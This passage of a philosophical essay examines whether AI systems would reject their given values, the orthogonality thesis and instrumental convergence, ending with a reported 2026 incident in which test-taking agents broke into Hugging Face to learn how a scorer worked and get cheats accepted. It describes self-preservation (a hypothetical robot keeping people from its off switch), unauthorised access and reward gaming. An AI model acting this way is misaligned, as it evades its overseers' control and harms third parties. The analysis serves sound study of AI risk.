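If Petersen is right, an AI could surprise its makers without rejecting any of the values they gave it. Suppose the garden robot starts with simple values for quick deliveries, a tidy garden and friendly neighbours. It might blend these into "being a good member of the household" and then refuse to fetch parcels for a guest it considers rude. The household would find this as annoying as rejection, but they could do more about it because they would know which simple values to adjust. Petersen doesn't claim this would be easy.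 He says designers would have to do at least as well as natural selection, which produced people whose goals can completely subvert reproduction.

### Whether intelligence would lead to good values

A more hopeful version of the claim is that a superintelligent AI would reconsider its values and choose good ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence would not ensure this. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) connects the thesis with Hume, who thought that skill in choosing means was compatible with any end. It contrasts Hume's view with that of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity to reason about means might also lead to moral insight.

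The thesis is awkward for Tubert and Tiehen too, because it allows human-level intelligence to be combined with our values. They could reply that this combination is possible but might not last.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. The first is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2022) argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same, and would then see that making endless paperclips is not worthwhile. They think the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, because an AI needs general intelligence to escape our control, but the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

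Dung replies that a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher and still not care about morality. He grants that it could probably reconsider its goals, but says it might have no motive to change them. For example, if its only goal is to make paperclips, becoming kinder would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

This argument works well for an AI with one precise final goal. But an AI with several vague or conflicting goals has to work out what they require and which matters most in order to pursue them. Language models may be closer to this second kind, because they learn from text by people with all sorts of values. Such an AI would have a motive to revise its goals, but it would be guided by the goals it already had, and nothing ensures that the result would be good.

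Dung considers why people revise their final goals if an AI wouldn't. He suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives like breathing and eating, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers make this less convincing, because they still feel hungry but act against that unrevised drive for something they care about more. Dung also suggests that people and AI systems may differ, since training may set an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning.

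The second objection, from ethical theory, assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

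Dung argues that the conclusion gives no protection even if all the premises are true, because internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Some people can discuss ethics brilliantly and feel no pull to act on it, and internalists usually say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same about an AI that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an answer Dung calls "not comforting".

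Dung also offers some positive evidence for the thesis, which is that developers can train an agent to excel at earning almost any reward, including a reward for moving in circles. He concludes that the reward function determines the agent's final goal, in a modest sense of "goal" that refers to patterns of behaviour. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample even in that sense, but it doesn't undermine Dung's main point. The agent became skilful without acquiring the goal its designers wanted, and no amount of skill at jumping would have corrected this. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward.

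*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a capable AI couldn't choose its own values, because intelligence can't exist without a built-in way of valuing things. An agent needs values to pick out what matters, because it would never finish considering every fact about the world. On this account, language models are intelligent because they have absorbed many human values.

This is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent must value *something*. To refute the orthogonality thesis, the paper would also have to show that those values must be good. It makes an exception for AI agents that people select for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, since these agents could evolve values that conflict with ours. Those values would come from selection, and the agents would not have chosen them, just as we did not choose to like sugar.

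### Sub-goals that lead to control

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, instead warns that AI agents able to create their own sub-goals will seek control, because more control helps with almost any other goal.

An AI can set its own sub-goals without choosing its final values. Suppose the household tells the garden robot to deliver every parcel, but somebody keeps locking the gate. The robot makes a sub-goal of getting the gate code. It then works out that it can't deliver anything while switched off, so it makes another sub-goal of keeping people away from the switch. Both sub-goals serve the goal the household gave it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats such sub-goals as a source of risk separate from the failure to specify the right objective.

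Hinton's warning even counts somewhat against the existentialist one. Bostrom includes keeping one's present goals among the things that help with almost any goal. A robot that stops caring about parcels, for example, will deliver fewer of them. An agent that seeks control to achieve its goal therefore also has a reason to protect that goal. There are exceptions. If the household will scrap the robot unless it accepts a new rule about the lawn, accepting the rule may lead to more deliveries.

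The general claim behind Hinton's warning is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have established only a weak version of it. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: there are some things, such as power, that would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
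- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. So the first claim doesn't imply the second. The second doesn't imply the third either, since nearly everyone wants some money but hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

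The usual way to bridge the gap is to say that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. He thinks the standard examples fall well short of that. One is the CoinRun researchers' key-collecting agent, a simple system trained on one game. Another is an imagined AI that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

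Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues published the model that most of these theorems build on. For example, suppose the garden robot can either be off for good or stay on and end up in one of three corners, and we give these four outcomes different rewards at random. Being off has the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so in the other three quarters the best plan is to stay on. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim either. The example shows one difficulty, since it counts every reward function equally, whereas training may make some goals far more likely than others.

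The best reply to Thorstad is that a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to its actions as an agent. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sometimes took risky actions that it nearly always labelled unethical when asked. GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours is evidence that it understands morality, but Dung's amoral philosopher would understand morality too. A defender of instrumental convergence could add that an agent might gain a lot of control through many small steps, each useful for its task, without having to decide that disempowering humanity was acceptable.

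This reply weakens Thorstad's evidence that language models would restrain themselves, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He is right that anyone who makes such a strong claim should have to support it.

### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds that within four hours the agents had found a general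 way to cheat on the test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

On this account, breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. It was a way to get information about the scorer, which the agents could use to get their cheats accepted. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

This supports part of Hinton's warning, because agents with an ordinary task sought access to systems without permission when it would help with the task. It is also evidence for Goal Pursuit, and it should make us more hesitant to rely on what models say they would do. But the test was about hacking, so breaking into a computer was a much smaller step for these agents than it would be for an agent booking a holiday. The agents also didn't need to want anything like the permanent control that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes in order to act this way.

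The goal of getting the scorer's approval is harder to classify. If training rewarded only honest solutions and the agents still learned to pursue approval by any means, that would be goal misgeneralisation. If graders sometimes accepted cheats during training, the agents would have been pursuing what they were rewarded for, and the fault would lie in the reward function. Determining which happened requires the training history as well as the investigators' account of the agents' motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

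As with o3, we can't tell whether approval was a final goal or a means of avoiding modification. But nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents had chosen a new final goal. They went to great lengths over a score that somebody else had set up, whereas an agent that had rejected its given values might have lost interest in the test. One agent did refuse to take part, and described what another was doing as malicious. It looks the most like an agent acting on its own values, but developers train models to refuse malicious requests, so it may have kept most closely to the values it was given.
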